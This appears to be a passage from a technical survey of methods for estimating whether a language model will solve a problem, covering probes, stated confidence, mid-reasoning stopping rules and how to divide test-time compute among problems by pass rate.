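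Recalibration helps a great deal, but often mainly by matching the estimates to the model's overall accuracy. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B gets 3% of answers right, and its stated probabilities were about 55 percentage points too high. Isotonic regression cut the Brier score from 0.467 to 0.027, but the rank correlation with the true pass rates only rose from 0.02 to 0.04. The recalibrated probabilities reflected that the model nearly always fails on such questions, but gave almost no information about which ones it can answer. Olmo's recalibrated score on MATH-500 is likewise no better than the constant guess. On TriviaQA, gpt-oss-20b's stated confidence is more informative, with a recalibrated score half that of the constant guess and a rank correlation of 0.67.

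A recalibration curve also reflects the average success rate on the problems used to fit it. The AIME curve was fitted on problems from competitions up to 2023 and tested on problems from 2024 to 2026. After recalibration, Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error was 0.17 on AIME, compared with 0.03 or less on five of the other datasets. In the table, its recalibrated stated confidence on AIME is still slightly worse than a constant guess.

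On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b solves 96% of the problems, and the constant does at least as well as every estimator. Brier scores are not very informative when a model nearly always succeeds. Rank correlation is more informative, and it is clearly higher for the probe (0.54) than for stated confidence (0.36), although the probe's Brier score is slightly worse.

Asking works well for gpt-oss-20b, perhaps partly because the model starts to solve the problem before giving its estimate. It is a reasoning model, and the prompt encourages it to reason, whereas Yang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off. Running gpt-oss-20b while forbidding it to solve the problem would show how much this helps. Giving the models three worked examples of the task didn't reliably help. It slightly improved their stated confidence on GSM8K, the school mathematics set, but slightly worsened it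 on TriviaQA.

The probes look good for the compute they use. Yang and colleagues also sampled 20 answers per question and used the share that agreed with the most common answer as an estimate. On TriviaQA, agreement scored 0.105 for Olmo, 0.124 for Qwen3-8B and 0.141 for gpt-oss-20b (lower is better). The probe was about as good for Olmo and better for the other two. Agreement fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. On MATH-500, agreement did much better than the probe for Qwen3-8B, scoring 0.028 against 0.047.

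However, probes need enough training problems. The probe for Qwen3-8B had a rank correlation of −0.01 on GPQA, which has only 348 problems to train on.

### Human difficulty is easier to find than the pass rate

A probe that predicts success may only be detecting that a problem is hard in general. Lugoloobi and colleagues separated general difficulty from the model's own chance of success using E2H-AMC, a set of about 4,000 problems from an American school competition. Each problem has a difficulty score calculated from students' results. They trained one set of linear probes to predict these scores and another to predict the model's pass rate. The table gives rank correlations on test problems.

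| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, word frequencies | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pass rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Pass rate, word frequencies | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
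| Pass rate, word count | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Probes on these models' activations predict what students find hard much better than what the model itself will get wrong. Part of the gap comes from sampling noise in the labels, which no probe can predict. The student scores are based on large numbers of test-takers, while the pass rates are based on 50 attempts for the Qwen models and only five for GPT-OSS-20B.

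The pass-rate probes still contain information that the student scores lack. At every level of reasoning effort, they predicted whether GPT-OSS-20B's majority answer over five attempts would be correct better than human difficulty did.

### Why more reasoning makes success harder to predict

As GPT-OSS-20B's effort setting goes from low to high, the probe's rank correlation with the pass rate drops from 0.58 to 0.40. Lugoloobi and colleagues found a similar drop when they predicted whether the majority answer would be correct. Averaged over three mathematics datasets, AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while accuracy rose from about 72% at low effort to 93% at high effort. If this holds generally, the estimates would be less useful for budgeting, because they would get worse as attempts use more compute.

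The average AUROC is weaker evidence than it appears because one of the three datasets, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. At high effort the model failed two of them, so the probe's AUROC of 0.375 on that set comes from comparing two failures with 28 successes. Without AIME, the average falls from 0.81 at low effort to 0.77 at high effort. AUROC rose slightly on MATH, from 0.848 to 0.855, and fell on GSM8K, from 0.767 to 0.680. The better evidence for a decline is the AMC set, which has 2,975 test problems and where AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691.

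Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal is still present at high effort but is no longer linear, so a weighted sum of activations can no longer extract it. They cite a small neural network that scored 0.76 at high effort, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. But that gain also comes from the two AIME failures, since the network did worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K. Its rank correlation with the pass rates for AMC problems fell to 0.11.

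Another explanation is that the pass rate itself became harder to predict. The word-frequency baseline's correlation with the pass rate also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, a larger proportional drop than the probe's. Word frequencies are the same at every effort setting, so the baseline's drop must come from the change in the pass rate rather than a change in the activations.

One reason could be that the probes have fewer failures to learn from when the model performs better. The AMC probes trained on 640 problems, of which the model failed around 250 at low effort and 100 at high effort. The MATH probes, which still predicted well at high effort, trained on 6,000 problems and had nearly 500 failures at that setting. At high effort the model also solves more problems on all five attempts, so more problems are tied and there is less of a ranking for any predictor to recover.

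Another possibility is that when a model reasons at length, success may depend on whether it finds the right idea or notices a slip several thousand tokens in, which a probe can't predict from the prompt. A comparison of four models with the same 7-billion-parameter ancestor gives this some support. On MATH, probes scored 0.846 for the version tuned for mathematics and 0.838 for the general instruction-tuned version, but 0.739 for the reasoning version. The reasoning model failed about as many of these problems as GPT-OSS-20B did at medium or high effort, so a shortage of failures doesn't explain its lower score. Training the low-effort probes on as few failures as the high-effort ones had would help distinguish the two explanations.

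Reasoning length is no substitute for an estimate of success. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B writes more on problems that students find hard, even when it solves them reliably, and that this pattern gets stronger at higher effort. They conclude that length tracks human difficulty rather than the model's own chance of failure. Their data are a little less clear-cut, because longer reasoning also correlated with lower success, and the problems humans find hard overlap with those the model fails. Even so, a model that writes more on problems it already solves reliably is not allocating compute by its own chance of success.

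### New kinds of problem

Most of these scores come from test problems that resemble the training problems. In deployment, an estimator is also used on other kinds of problems, where its errors can be very large. Yang and colleagues took a probe for gpt-oss-20b trained on MATH, where the model nearly always succeeds, and tested it on SimpleQA, where the model answers 4% of questions correctly. The Brier score was 0.80, so the probe must have predicted success almost every time. Predicting a zero chance of success on every question would have scored below 0.04. A probe trained on SimpleQA did just as badly on GSM8K, with a score of 0.85.

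Probes transferred better within mathematics, but the results varied by model. For Qwen3-8B, the probe trained on MATH scored 0.077 on AIME, close to the 0.058 of a probe trained on older AIME problems. For gpt-oss-20b, the MATH probe scored 0.253, which is worse than random guessing, while the AIME probe scored 0.097.

These errors make the estimates too high or too low, but the estimates might still rank the problems correctly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They found their correctness direction on TriviaQA and measured its AUROC on other subjects.

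| Test questions | AUROC of the TriviaQA direction, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

A classifier trained for comparison on text embeddings, numerical summaries of a question's meaning made by a separate model, beat the direction on TriviaQA for five of the six models. But it almost always did worse on new subjects, and on simple sums it was around or below chance. These weaker results are the best evidence here that the activations contain information about the model and not just about the question. The direction also beat the models' stated confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons.

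On GSM8K every method was close to chance. The difficulty seems to be problems with several steps. It can't be arithmetic itself, because the direction worked well on simple sums and the trivia-trained predictor of Kadavath and colleagues also transferred to arithmetic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues instead read the GSM8K result as a sign that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness separately. Probes trained on GSM8K itself predict success there reasonably well, and Lugoloobi and colleagues got 0.77 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the information is present, but a probe for mathematics apparently has to be trained on mathematics.

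The GSM8K result might not hold for a model that reasons in writing. The six models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems, while the three models of Yang and colleagues, none larger than about 20 billion parameters, all solved more than 93%. The prompts given to the six models probably drew short answers without written working. If so, the experiment shows only that a trivia direction doesn't predict whether a model will solve a multi-step arithmetic problem without writing out the steps.

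### Familiar problems

The correctness direction may partly measure familiarity. In one of the six models, Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A. A. Milne's birth year also scored high, but the model's answer was off by ten years. Familiarity is a sound basis for estimating factual recall, because a model has usually seen the facts about famous people many times, but having seen a similar problem is weaker evidence that the model will solve one that needs working out.

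Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, argue that memorised problems inflate models' judgments of what they can do. They had four models write problems in science, technology, engineering and medicine that each model then confirmed it could solve. They made three altered versions of each problem by swapping technical terms for related ones, translating the instructions into another European language, shifting the numbers by about 15% and reordering lists. The models could answer each altered problem or declare it infeasible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declared 46% infeasible, Mistral Large 58%, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 79% each.

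Judgments that change so easily are a poor basis for a compute budget, and memorisation is only one possible cause of the changes. Every original problem had passed two checks for feasibility, so randomness could only change judgments from feasible to infeasible, and the study did not control for this by having the models judge the unaltered problems again under the final prompt. Changing the numbers can also make a problem invalid, for example by altering a physical constant, and Kale and Nadadur checked about a tenth of their problems by hand. They also did not measure whether the models' answers were right, so it is unclear whether the later judgments were accurate or too cautious about unfamiliar wording.

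### Larger and newer models

Most probe results come from models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, because researchers outside the large companies need models with open weights that they can run many times. For the strongest models, nearly all the evidence comes from stated confidence.

*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their probability of completing command-line tasks from two benchmarks, given only the task description. All of the models were overconfident on both. On the easier benchmark, the average estimate exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for the large model GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. The models gave lower estimates for the harder tasks, but their success rates fell further. Bigger models seem to be better calibrated, but a 13-point gap is still enough to cause errors in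 decisions that depend on a threshold.

The error is larger for open conjectures in mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures and state its chance of solving each. The probabilities were useful for ranking the conjectures but badly wrong as success rates. The model kept only conjectures it rated at 50% or more, so the experiment can't show whether its lower estimates are more accurate. Thirteen of the 100 had to be dropped, and some of the rest had similar proof strategies, so the effective sample is smaller than 87.

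A model may give a more useful estimate when asked about something other than its confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate, from 1 to 10, their confidence, their ability and the effort a task demanded. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. Effort was most informative on tasks that need reasoning, while confidence and ability did better on recall. The models gave these ratings after answering, when they had more information than they would have before starting.

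In a further experiment, six of the models considered one or more of these qualities before each task and could then decline it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 28.2% of a hard set of questions correctly when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer was 35.2% if it had first considered its confidence, 39.4% if it had considered effort, and 41.5% if it had considered all three qualities. For Llama 3.3 70B, considering effort was slightly worse than considering confidence.

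Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report an F1 score for the decisions to decline, which combines the share of declined questions that the model would have failed with the share of all failures that it declined. Claude's score rose from 0.487 with confidence ratings to 0.594 with effort ratings. This increase is hard to interpret, because a model that fails 72% of the questions would score 0.84 by declining every one. Gemini 3 Flash, at the other extreme, hardly declined any questions, even though its ratings before the task carried useful information about which ones it would fail. Its accuracy on the questions it answered never rose more than a percentage point above the 52.4% it got when it had to answer them all.

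## Revising the estimate while the model is working

Even a perfect estimate made from the problem alone can't distinguish attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. The text of an attempt can help, because it may show that the model has set up the right equation or dropped a minus sign. A revised estimate is the probability that the attempt will succeed, given the problem and the text so far. In reinforcement learning, this is called the value function when a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

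Before the first token, the value equals the pass rate. It then moves up and down as the model writes, but not in a predictable direction. If the value is 0.4 now, its average over all the ways the model might continue is also 0.4. The value depends only on whether the final answer will be correct. A model can fix an early mistake or spoil a correct intermediate result, so checking whether the work is right so far is not the same as estimating the value.

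### Stopping a failing attempt

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, estimate the value with a small probe. They let the model finish an attempt at each training problem, grade the final answer as right or wrong, and label every token in the attempt with that grade. The probe learns to predict this label from each token's activations. Similar partial solutions can lead to right or wrong answers, so the best prediction is the share that lead to right answers, which is the value. Davidov and colleagues prove that training recovers the value exactly if the probe is flexible enough to represent it.

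When the model works on a new problem, the probe runs at every token, and the attempt stops as soon as the estimate falls below r, the worth of abstaining. If the fallback is to pass the problem to a stronger model, for example, r could be that model's chance of solving it, less the cost of asking. Here is an invented attempt with r = 0.3:

| Tokens written | Latest step | Value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
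| 0 | None | 0.40 | Continue |
| 100 | Sets up the right equation | 0.55 | Continue |
| 200 | Makes a sign error | 0.25 | Stop |

Stopping at token 200 earns 0.3, while finishing the attempt would earn 0.25 on average and use more tokens. If the decision had been based on the prompt alone, the attempt would have run to the end.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with a perfect value function, this rule earns at least as much on average as never stopping, and strictly more if the value ever falls below r. It also earns at least as much as a single decision made from the prompt. However, it can do worse than a single check at some later point if an attempt's value can fall below r and then recover.

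In the sign error example, suppose the model reviews its work at token 300. It has a 25% chance of finding the error, which would raise the value of finishing to 0.85. Otherwise that value drops to 0.05. The average is still 0.25, so the rule stops at token 200 and gets 0.3. Waiting for the review, then finishing only if the model finds the error, would give 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.44. The rule stops too early because it compares stopping now with finishing the attempt whatever happens, and leaves out the option of stopping later.

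This calculation doesn't penalize token use, so waiting never makes the decision worse, and the best time to decide is just before the model answers. The reason to stop earlier is to save compute, which the formula includes only if the developer raises r to account for it. Davidov and colleagues also prove that the rule is optimal when the underlying model is optimal, but this result has little bearing on real models. An optimal model would always write the best available answer, so its value would never change during an attempt and monitoring it would serve no purpose.

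### Accuracy on the problems that remain

Davidov and colleagues tested the rule with two small open models from 2024, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They set the threshold so the rule would stop a chosen share of attempts, then measured accuracy on the rest. The comparison methods, which included a probe and a yes-or-no question, each made one decision, either from the prompt or after a fixed number of tokens. The table gives results on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, when each method abstained on 90% of the problems.

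| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | Best decision from the prompt | Best decision at token 100 | Stopping at any token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

The probe clearly picks out good attempts, but these percentages cover only the tenth of problems that the model answered. As a share of all problems, Qwen's correct answers fell from 43% to about 9%, and Phi-3's from 16% to about 6%. Qwen would have solved about 38% of the problems it abandoned, so the fallback must solve more than 38% of them to raise the total. On GSM8K, where both models get 87% or 88% right, stopping a tenth of the attempts raised accuracy on the rest to 92%, which implies that four or five of every ten stopped attempts would have succeeded.

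The advantage over the other methods is partly due to how much text each one uses. An attempt is kept only if its estimate stays above the threshold at every token, so the probe has processed every kept answer to the end. The other methods used at most 100 tokens. A fairer comparison would be with a method that combines a decision from the prompt with a check of the finished answer, since the check takes almost no extra compute once the model has written the answer.

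Even when the rule stopped only 10% of attempts, it stopped them in the first half of the solution on average. At that rate, it saved 63–86% as many tokens as abstaining equally often based on the prompt alone. When it stopped 90% of attempts, it saved 92–95% as many.

### A less favourable test

Zhou and colleagues re-implemented the rule as a baseline for their own method of training a model to give up. They used newer models that reason for thousands of tokens, and the rule often greatly reduced the number of correct answers. On the competition set Omni-MATH, it lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 54.5% to 41.4%.

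Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the papers score abstentions. Zhou and colleagues count them as wrong answers, so a rule that only stops attempts can raise accuracy only by luck. Scored this way, Qwen2.5's accuracy in Davidov and colleagues' results would fall from 43% to 9%. It is more useful to compare the rule with skipping problems at random, which reduces accuracy and tokens in the same proportion. The rule is informative if it keeps a larger share of the accuracy than of the tokens.

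| Model and benchmark | Accuracy without and with the rule | Share of accuracy kept | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 88.8% → 87.8% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B, Omni-MATH | 54.5% → 41.4% | 76% | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 63.3% → 54.0% | 85% | 75% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA (science) | 50.9% → 32.1% | 63% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B, Omni-MATH | 44.4% → 29.9% | 67% | 48% |
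| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B, LSAT (logic) | 30.4% → 4.3% | 14% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 14B, LSAT (logic) | 42.8% → 9.6% | 22% | 39% |

The rule beats random skipping by a moderate margin on hard mathematics and barely on the science questions. It does clearly worse than random skipping for the two distilled models on logic problems.

Poor transfer from mathematics probably explains the results on logic. Davidov and colleagues found that a probe trained on GSM8K worked almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained there, and that the reverse was only slightly worse, but both datasets are mathematics. Zhou and colleagues say the probe they tested was also fitted to mathematics, and it seems to have classified other kinds of reasoning as failure.

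The threshold is another likely cause. Davidov and colleagues set it separately for each dataset to stop a fixed share of attempts, so only the probe's ranking of attempts mattered. On new problems, the share stopped was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. Zhou and colleagues kept each method's settings the same across seven benchmarks, so the absolute level of the probe's scores mattered too. Davidov and colleagues had found their own probe somewhat miscalibrated.

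Longer reasoning could also make the rule less reliable. A model that often goes back over its work has more chances to recover from a poor start, which is the exception in the proof. With more checks, a noisy probe's score is also more likely to fall below the threshold by mistake. If each independent check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 20 checks stop 18% of good attempts and 200 stop 87%. Letting the low-scoring attempts finish and counting how many succeed would show how much these errors reduce accuracy.

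### Predicting success and remaining length together

Whether an attempt is worth finishing depends on how much work is left as well as its chance of success. An attempt with a 20% chance is probably worth finishing if it needs only 50 more tokens, while one with a 40% chance may not be if it needs another 20,000. ZIP-RC, a method from *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2025), predicts both quantities at every token.

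ZIP-RC reads its predictions from the model's ordinary output, which includes scores for some tokens that the model never uses. It arranges these scores in a grid and converts them into probabilities. Each cell of the grid stands for a range of final rewards and a range of remaining lengths. The software then prevents the model from writing any of the unused tokens. The method requires further training, but no second model or extra pass through the network. Manvi and colleagues trained the model on about 100,000 graded attempts, with a penalty for changing its normal choice of tokens. The reward is a learned estimate of whether the finished answer is correct, because the system later uses such estimates to choose among answers.

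With several attempts running in parallel, ZIP-RC scores each possible set of attempts by this formula:

expected best reward − β × [α × total remaining tokens + (1 − α) × remaining tokens in the longest attempt]

Here β sets the penalty for computation, and α sets how much total compute matters relative to waiting time. The expected best reward depends on the whole predicted distribution, not just its average. For example, a second attempt adds nothing if every attempt would earn exactly 0.5, but if each attempt independently earns 0 or 1 with equal probability, a second one raises the expected best reward from 0.5 to 0.75.

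At regular intervals, the system compares options that each specify which unfinished attempts to continue, how many new ones to start, and a length limit. It treats any attempt that would run past the limit as worth nothing, and runs the option with the highest score until the next check. When waiting time matters most, it tends to start many attempts and plan to drop those that don't finish soon. It can do this only because it predicts reward and length jointly, which lets it estimate how good the attempts that finish early will be.

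Manvi and colleagues compared ZIP-RC on three small models with other methods that used a similar amount of compute. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, then on a mixture of four mathematics sets.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | LFM2-1.2B | LFM2-350M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over three attempts | 53.1% / 91.0% | 49.6% / 83.8% | 26.9% / 68.8% |
| Vote weighted by the model's self-evaluation | 59.4% / 91.6% | 55.1% / 84.9% | 31.4% / 71.1% |
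| Dropping attempts with predicted reward below 0.4 | 43.3% / 88.9% | 57.5% / 85.8% | 21.7% / 67.8% |
| ZIP-RC | 65.8% / 92.2% | 60.9% / 86.0% | 38.8% / 74.1% |

ZIP-RC is best in every column. On AIME it gains 11 to 13 points over the majority vote, but only about half that over the weighted vote, which also uses a learned judgment of each answer. AIME has just 30 problems, and the gains on the mixture are much smaller.

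"Similar cost" here mostly means similar waiting time. The measure gives 90% of the weight to the length of the longest attempt and 10% to total compute, so ZIP-RC, which could run up to eight attempts, may have used more tokens than a majority vote over three. When Manvi and colleagues counted only total compute, ZIP-RC still did better than majority voting.

Dropping attempts based on predicted reward alone did worse than the majority vote for two of the three models. This rule is close to Davidov and colleagues' and has a similar weakness on hard problems. If a model usually fails a problem, nearly all its attempts fall below a fixed threshold, including the few that would have succeeded. ZIP-RC instead estimates what each attempt adds to the set, so it can keep an unpromising attempt when no better one is available.

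ZIP-RC's predictions are far from exact. At the start of an attempt, the total variation distance between the predicted grid and the grid measured from 256 real attempts was 0.45 to 0.48, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. This measure is strict because it counts a prediction that is off by one cell as completely wrong. At the end of an attempt, ZIP-RC correctly predicted whether the answer was right in 82% to 88% of cases.

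A version that takes less compute, because it trains only the model's output layer, makes worse predictions. With Qwen3-1.7B, it recognised 12% of wrong answers at the end of an attempt, compared with 82% for the full method. It also overestimated how much rewards vary between attempts, which makes extra attempts look more valuable than they are. It therefore used far too much compute when only total compute counted, though it still helped when waiting time mattered most.

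### Stated confidence during reasoning

A simpler approach is to ask the model how confident it is after it has reasoned for a while. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues that this can mislead because a model commits to an answer early and then writes text that supports it. Longer reasoning would then raise confidence even when the answer is wrong.

The evidence for this is weak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 47 trick questions under four prompts, which ranged from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. With no reasoning, average confidence was about 95% and accuracy was 46%. With the most reasoning, confidence was 98% and accuracy was 74%. Overconfidence, the gap between the two, therefore roughly halved. It grew only between the second and third prompts, where accuracy fell from 73% to 65%.

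Only 42% of the responses in the study were usable, and uncertain answers may have been excluded more often. The reported expected calibration errors, between 0.015 and 0.104, can't be right, because this measure can't be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, which was at least 0.245. The averages still suggest that a rule for stopping when confidence falls would almost never end an attempt, because confidence stayed between 95% and 99% while accuracy varied by 28 points.

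### Token confidence and length

Some systems use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens as it writes, instead of asking it for an estimate. DeepConf, a popular method, measures how strongly the model favours its top candidates for each token and averages this over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. It scores an attempt by its lowest average, and can stop an attempt when the average falls below a threshold. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested the score on 8,000 attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 16 attempts per problem.

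The table gives AUROC for attempts at the same problem.

| Score | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest average confidence, with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Once Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score was no better than chance. Length affects the score partly because confidence drifts slowly up and down, so a longer attempt has more chances to reach a low point. Within long MATH-500 attempts, the lowest average confidence fell by 0.74 as the text grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. It fell by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same attempts, which removes the slow drift.

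Stopping attempts based on token confidence did not help either. With half the compute needed to run all 16 attempts, a majority vote over fewer attempts was right on 90.0% of the MATH-500 problems, against 88.4% for the best stopping rule. On GSM8K the methods were about equal. The MATH-500 gap is only about three problems out of 200, and DeepConf's reported gains came from much larger models on harder problems, so the method may still work there.

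Length alone is a poor stopping rule because some problems need long attempts, even though shorter attempts at the same problem are more often correct. Mallappa found that cutting off every attempt at a fixed length did far worse than running fewer attempts. In Manvi and colleagues' tests, discarding attempts longer than 8,000 tokens lowered Qwen3-1.7B's majority-vote accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 25.1%.

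The same effect could make Davidov and colleagues' probe look better than it is. Their rule also depends on the lowest estimate in an attempt, and they note that wrong solutions tend to be longer. The probe was trained on graded answers, so it may well detect more than length, but they did not compare it with a method that uses only length. Ranking their finished attempts by length would show how much of the 91% comes from what the probe detects in the reasoning, beyond its length.

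## Turning success probabilities into a compute budget

Stopping a failing attempt saves compute on one problem. Dividing a budget among many problems is a separate decision, because each attempt at one problem leaves less compute for the others. The simplest approach is to fix the number of attempts at each problem in advance. Suppose that each problem's pass rate is known, that attempts are independent and use the same amount of compute, and that a problem counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds.

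### The gain from one more attempt

By the pass@k formula, a model with pass rate p on a problem solves it within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Another attempt helps only if the first k fail and the new one succeeds, so it raises the expected number of solved problems by p(1 − p)^k. The best way to spend a budget is to give each attempt to the problem where this gain is currently largest.

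To see why, we can list the gains from each problem's first attempt, second attempt and so on. Every list runs from largest to smallest, since each gain is the previous one multiplied by 1 − p. An allocation's value is the sum of the gains from its attempts, so no allocation of 12 attempts can be worth more than the sum of the 12 largest gains across all the lists. Those 12 always form a possible allocation, because an attempt never has a larger gain than an earlier attempt at the same problem.

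After k attempts at a problem, the gain from another is highest at p = 1/(k + 1) and falls as p moves away from that value. A first attempt (k = 0) adds the most on the easiest problem. After one attempt at every problem, the next adds the most where the pass rate is 0.5, and after nine attempts, where it is 0.1. Another attempt adds little on a near-certain problem because the earlier attempts have almost surely solved it, and little on a near-hopeless problem because the new attempt will almost surely fail.

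### Three problems, two budgets

The table compares three ways to divide compute among three problems with pass rates p of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.01: the best allocation, equal shares, and shares proportional to 1 − p, which give harder problems more.

| Budget and rule | Attempts at p = 0.8 | Attempts at p = 0.2 | Attempts at p = 0.01 | Expected solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, largest gain first | 3 | 9 | 0 | 1.86 |
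| 12, equal shares | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.63 |
| 12, in proportion to 1 − p | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1.53 |
| 600, largest gain first | 7 | 39 | 554 | 3.00 |
| 600, equal shares | 200 | 200 | 200 | 2.87 |
| 600, in proportion to 1 − p | 60 | 241 | 299 | 2.95 |

With 12 attempts, the hardest problem should get none. Its first attempt adds 0.01 to the expected number of problems solved, while the ninth attempt at the middle problem adds 0.034. The hardest problem should get its first attempt only when the budget reaches 18. With 600 attempts, it should get 92% of them, because further attempts at the other two add almost nothing. The rule that favours harder problems does worse than equal shares with 12 attempts and better with 600.

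### A price for attempts

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, gives a formula for the best way to divide attempts among problems when fractional attempts are allowed. Let r = −ln(1 − p), where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds; r is close to p when p is small. The best number of attempts is ln(r/λ)/r if r is above λ, and zero otherwise. Each problem that gets attempts should receive them until the gain per additional attempt falls to λ, and a larger budget means a lower λ. Bae does not claim the formula is new. It is closely related to B. O. Koopman's 1957 results on dividing search effort.

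| Pass rate | Attempts at λ = 0.03 | Attempts at λ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 120.3 |
| 0.05 | 10.5 | 55.3 |
| 0.08 | 12.3 | 39.9 |
| 0.2 | 9.0 | 19.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

The higher penalty per attempt roughly reproduces the 12-attempt budget above. Problems with pass rates below about 3% get no attempts. The number of attempts peaks at a pass rate near 8%, then falls as problems get easier. With the lower penalty, the cut-off drops to 0.3% and the peak moves to 0.8%. In both cases, harder problems get more attempts only among those with pass rates above the peak.

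### From choosing a method to moving the budget

An influential early study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), gave every question the same compute budget and chose how to spend it according to difficulty. The researchers sorted 500 competition mathematics questions into five levels by the pass rate of Google's PaLM 2-S*. Sampling complete answers and picking the one that a learned scorer rated highest worked best on easier questions. A step-by-step search guided by the scorer did better on moderately hard ones. Choosing the method by level roughly matched plain sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of the questions.

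Snell and colleagues acknowledge that these savings leave out the compute needed to measure difficulty. They measured it with 2,048 attempts per question, eight times their largest search budget of 256. Their choice of method also may not carry over to other models. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) compared strategies on eight open models and four datasets and found that no single strategy was best across all of them.

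In *Learning How Hard to Think*, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) reduced the compute needed to measure pass rates by predicting them from the prompt. They then gave each attempt to the problem with the largest predicted gain. Yang and colleagues later applied the same rule to their own estimates. On mathematics problems, with an average of eight or more attempts per problem, the method performed as well as dividing attempts equally, but used 25–50% less compute.

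On programming problems, allocating attempts by predicted gain did better than equal shares below eight attempts per problem but worse at high budgets. Damani and colleagues attribute the poor results at high budgets to small prediction errors on the half of the problems that had a measured pass rate of zero. If the predictor rates an impossible problem at 1%, the 101st attempt at it has a predicted gain of 0.0037, slightly more than the 19th attempt at a problem rated 20%. With a large budget, attempts therefore go to problems that the model will never solve. Damani and colleagues avoided the loss by grouping problems with similar predictions and giving every problem in a group the same number of attempts, worked out in advance on other data.

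They also split the problems into thirds by predicted pass rate. At the lowest budget, most attempts went to the easy and medium thirds; at the highest, most went to the hard third, as the formula implies.

### Do harder problems deserve more?

Wu, Xie and colleagues (March 2026) argue in *CODA* that harder questions should get more compute. They treat the number of tokens in an answer as the budget and assume that, at any fixed budget, a harder question gains at least as much from extra tokens as an easier one. According to a footnote, their training method doesn't depend on this assumption.

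For independent attempts, the assumption holds only when every pass rate is above 1/(k + 1). After four attempts at each problem in the example, one more raises the chance of solving the easiest problem by 0.001, the middle one by 0.082 and the hardest by 0.010. The middle problem should therefore come before both the easiest and the hardest. After 200 attempts each, only the hardest would still benefit noticeably from more attempts.

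CODA trains a model by reinforcement learning on 16 attempts per question. Longer correct answers earn a smaller reward when more than three quarters of the attempts succeed, and a bonus when fewer than a quarter do. Wrong answers earn nothing whatever their length, so the model has no incentive to reason for longer on questions it never solves.

On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 812 tokens per answer after ordinary reinforcement learning and 203 after training with CODA, with the same accuracy of 92.9%. On AIME 2025, CODA hardly changed the average length (from 7,389 tokens to 7,275), and accuracy went from 22.1% to 22.9%. When Wu and colleagues sorted questions by success rate, the CODA model used more tokens than the ordinary one on the hardest questions. But its average length was no greater on any of the eight benchmarks, at any of the three model sizes they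 trained. The experiments are therefore good evidence for spending less on easy questions but weak evidence for spending more on hard ones.

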